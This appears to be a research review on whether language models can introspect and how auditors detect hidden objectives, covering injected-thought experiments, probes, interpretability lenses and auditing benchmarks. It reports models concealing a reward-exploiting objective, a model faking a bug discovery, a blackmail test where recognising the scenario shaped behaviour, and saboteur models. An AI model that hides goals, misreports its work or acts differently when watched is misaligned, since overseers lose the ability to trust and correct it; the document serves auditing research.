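*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for genuine introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before describing it. Lindsey could test the last condition only indirectly.

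Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could notice a "thought" planted in their internal activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activity when a prompt mentioned the word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word and named the concept correctly.

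With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the models Anthropic had released to the public reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its successes.

A yes from such a model is therefore much more informative than a no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of this task in which half of the trials contain no injection. A model with Opus 4.1's success rate and no false alarms would answer no in 80% of the trials with an injection and in all of the others. After a no, the chance of an injection would still be 44%. Even if false alarms occurred 3% of the time, which 100 clean trials can't rule out, the chance of an injection after a yes would be 87%.

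Lindsey got these figures by telling the model what to look for. When the question was only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Someone who asks an agent about its meta-objective is closer to this second case, because they don't know what to tell it to look for. In other trials, the model denied having an injected thought while its wording showed the influence of one. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, it said it detected nothing and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

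Another of Lindsey's experiments tests explanations of past choices more directly. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before that point, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its account of what it had intended therefore depended on its internal state, as Lindsey's conditions require, but its claim to have chosen the word was false.

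Models can sometimes describe dispositions they acquired in training. The best-studied example is a model that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. It added chocolate to recipes, for instance, because it had learned that reward models gave this higher scores. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version of the model. This version readily explained that its odd habits came from biases in reward models until it was trained to keep the objective secret. After that, it almost never did, although it exploited the biases as much as before.

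Even in its early confessions, the model may have been repeating what it had read rather than introspecting. The researchers had trained it on documents that described the biases and mentioned a study from Oxford, and it cited an Oxford study in its explanation. An agent that learned to stop early because of a length penalty would probably have read no such description of itself.

### Reading internal activity

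Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from that activity. For example, they could train a probe on thousands of the repair agent's steps, each labelled by whether the agent submitted soon afterwards. If the probe predicts submission before the trace mentions it, the network already contained information about the decision. But the network may not use that information, so researchers have to change the activity and see whether the decision changes.

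Young cites probe work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often commit to an answer early but, instead of stopping, continue to write out reasoning that no longer affects it. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning has less and less influence on the answer after a point 70–85% of the way through the chain. A model may therefore have already chosen its answer when it still appears to be weighing its options in the trace.

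Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. It breaks internal activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers work out what each one represents from the text that activates it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature that was active when their model exploited supposed biases by recommending films, using needless decimal points or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the training documents about those biases. In the original model, though, the same feature responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

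In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that translates internal activity into words. Their Jacobian lens measures how activity at one layer affects what a model is likely to say, then or later:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

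Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in that activity on the final layer at the same position or any later one $t'$. $W_U$ converts activity in the final layer into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never does.

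One case involves a decision about when to give up and what to report. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and then "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the representations they found affect behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It never tried to in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed representations of words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it didn't attempt blackmail in most runs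 even without recognising it.

They also repeated the injected-thought experiment. Disabling the 1% of the network's attention heads that best relay these representations from one position to another cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. This is good evidence that such reports depend on specific parts of the network, but it doesn't establish that the same parts have access to the reasons for deciding to stop.

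The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss one like "stop before the context gets too long". Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through these representations, just as models can produce fluent text without them. Stopping a run could become such a behaviour, because an agent may do it thousands of times in training.

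### Finding a planted objective

Researchers test such methods by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues first did this with their reward-model exploiter, which four human teams investigated. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to stick with an early guess.

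*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. Its auditing agent wrote 25,000 tokens for each investigation and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The most useful tool was a second language model that wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue. In a third experiment, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked an auditor to identify which three of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

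| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent, on Marks and colleagues' model | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | 13% of attempts |
| Many AI agents together, on the same model | The same | 42% of attempts |
| AI agent in *AuditBench* | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| The same agent with the best tool | Chat and varied openings | 58.0% of attempts |
| AI agent alone, on the saboteurs | About 2,100 test conversations | One of three saboteurs |
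| Human with the AI agent, on the saboteurs | The same conversations | All five models correct within two hours |

The saboteurs were the easiest targets because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage, but the agent working alone still missed two. It flagged their sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human succeeded by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit that reports only averages could similarly miss an occasional bad stopping decision.

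Reading internal activity helped less than one might expect. Anthropic's agents needed both interpretability tools and a search of the training data to find the objective in Marks and colleagues' model. But in *AuditBench*, the best tools used only the model's text, and another tool, which steered the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools revealed good evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't tell from noise, so a more skilled auditor might benefit more from them.

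### When nobody planted the objective

A planted objective is easier to confirm than one that arose by accident, because the experimenters know what it is. When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to Marks and colleagues' model, they looked for the words "reward" and "bias". Both appeared consistently, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This is convincing, but an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which words to look for and has no otherwise similar model that is known not to have the objective.

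An auditor who searches without a specific prediction can easily find features that only look meaningful. If the auditor examines 10,000 features, and each irrelevant one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to be about finishing early, about ten will look relevant by accident. The auditor can't check the features that look relevant against a known objective, so they have to test whether each one predicts choices they haven't yet seen.

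Planted objectives may also be unusually visible because many of these models learned them from documents that describe the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues studied another model that was trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks and later rewarded for solving such tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its activity before the rewarded training, so the lens may partly have been detecting what the model had learned from the documents. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models, but that tool gave much smaller gains on the others. A stopping habit learned from rewards is probably more like the behaviours learned from examples, which were harder to audit.

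Some meta-objectives may be outside the model. In *SpecBench*, for example, the preference for the fake compiler was in the outer loop's ranking rule, so no study of the coding model's activity would have found it.

Even when the selection happens inside a network, it may have no single representation. Suppose the repair agent has a 2% chance of stopping at each step, which gives an average run of 50 steps. Training then adds 20 small tendencies, such as wrapping up after a long log or avoiding unopened files, and each raises the chance of stopping by 0.2 percentage points. The chance is now 6%, and the average run lasts about 17 steps. The agent selects strongly for short runs, but no part of the network needs to represent the aim of keeping them short. Removing one tendency would lengthen the average run by only about half a step, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise. Removing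 all 20 would restore the 50-step average, but the experimenter would first have to discover from the agent's behavior that they belong together.
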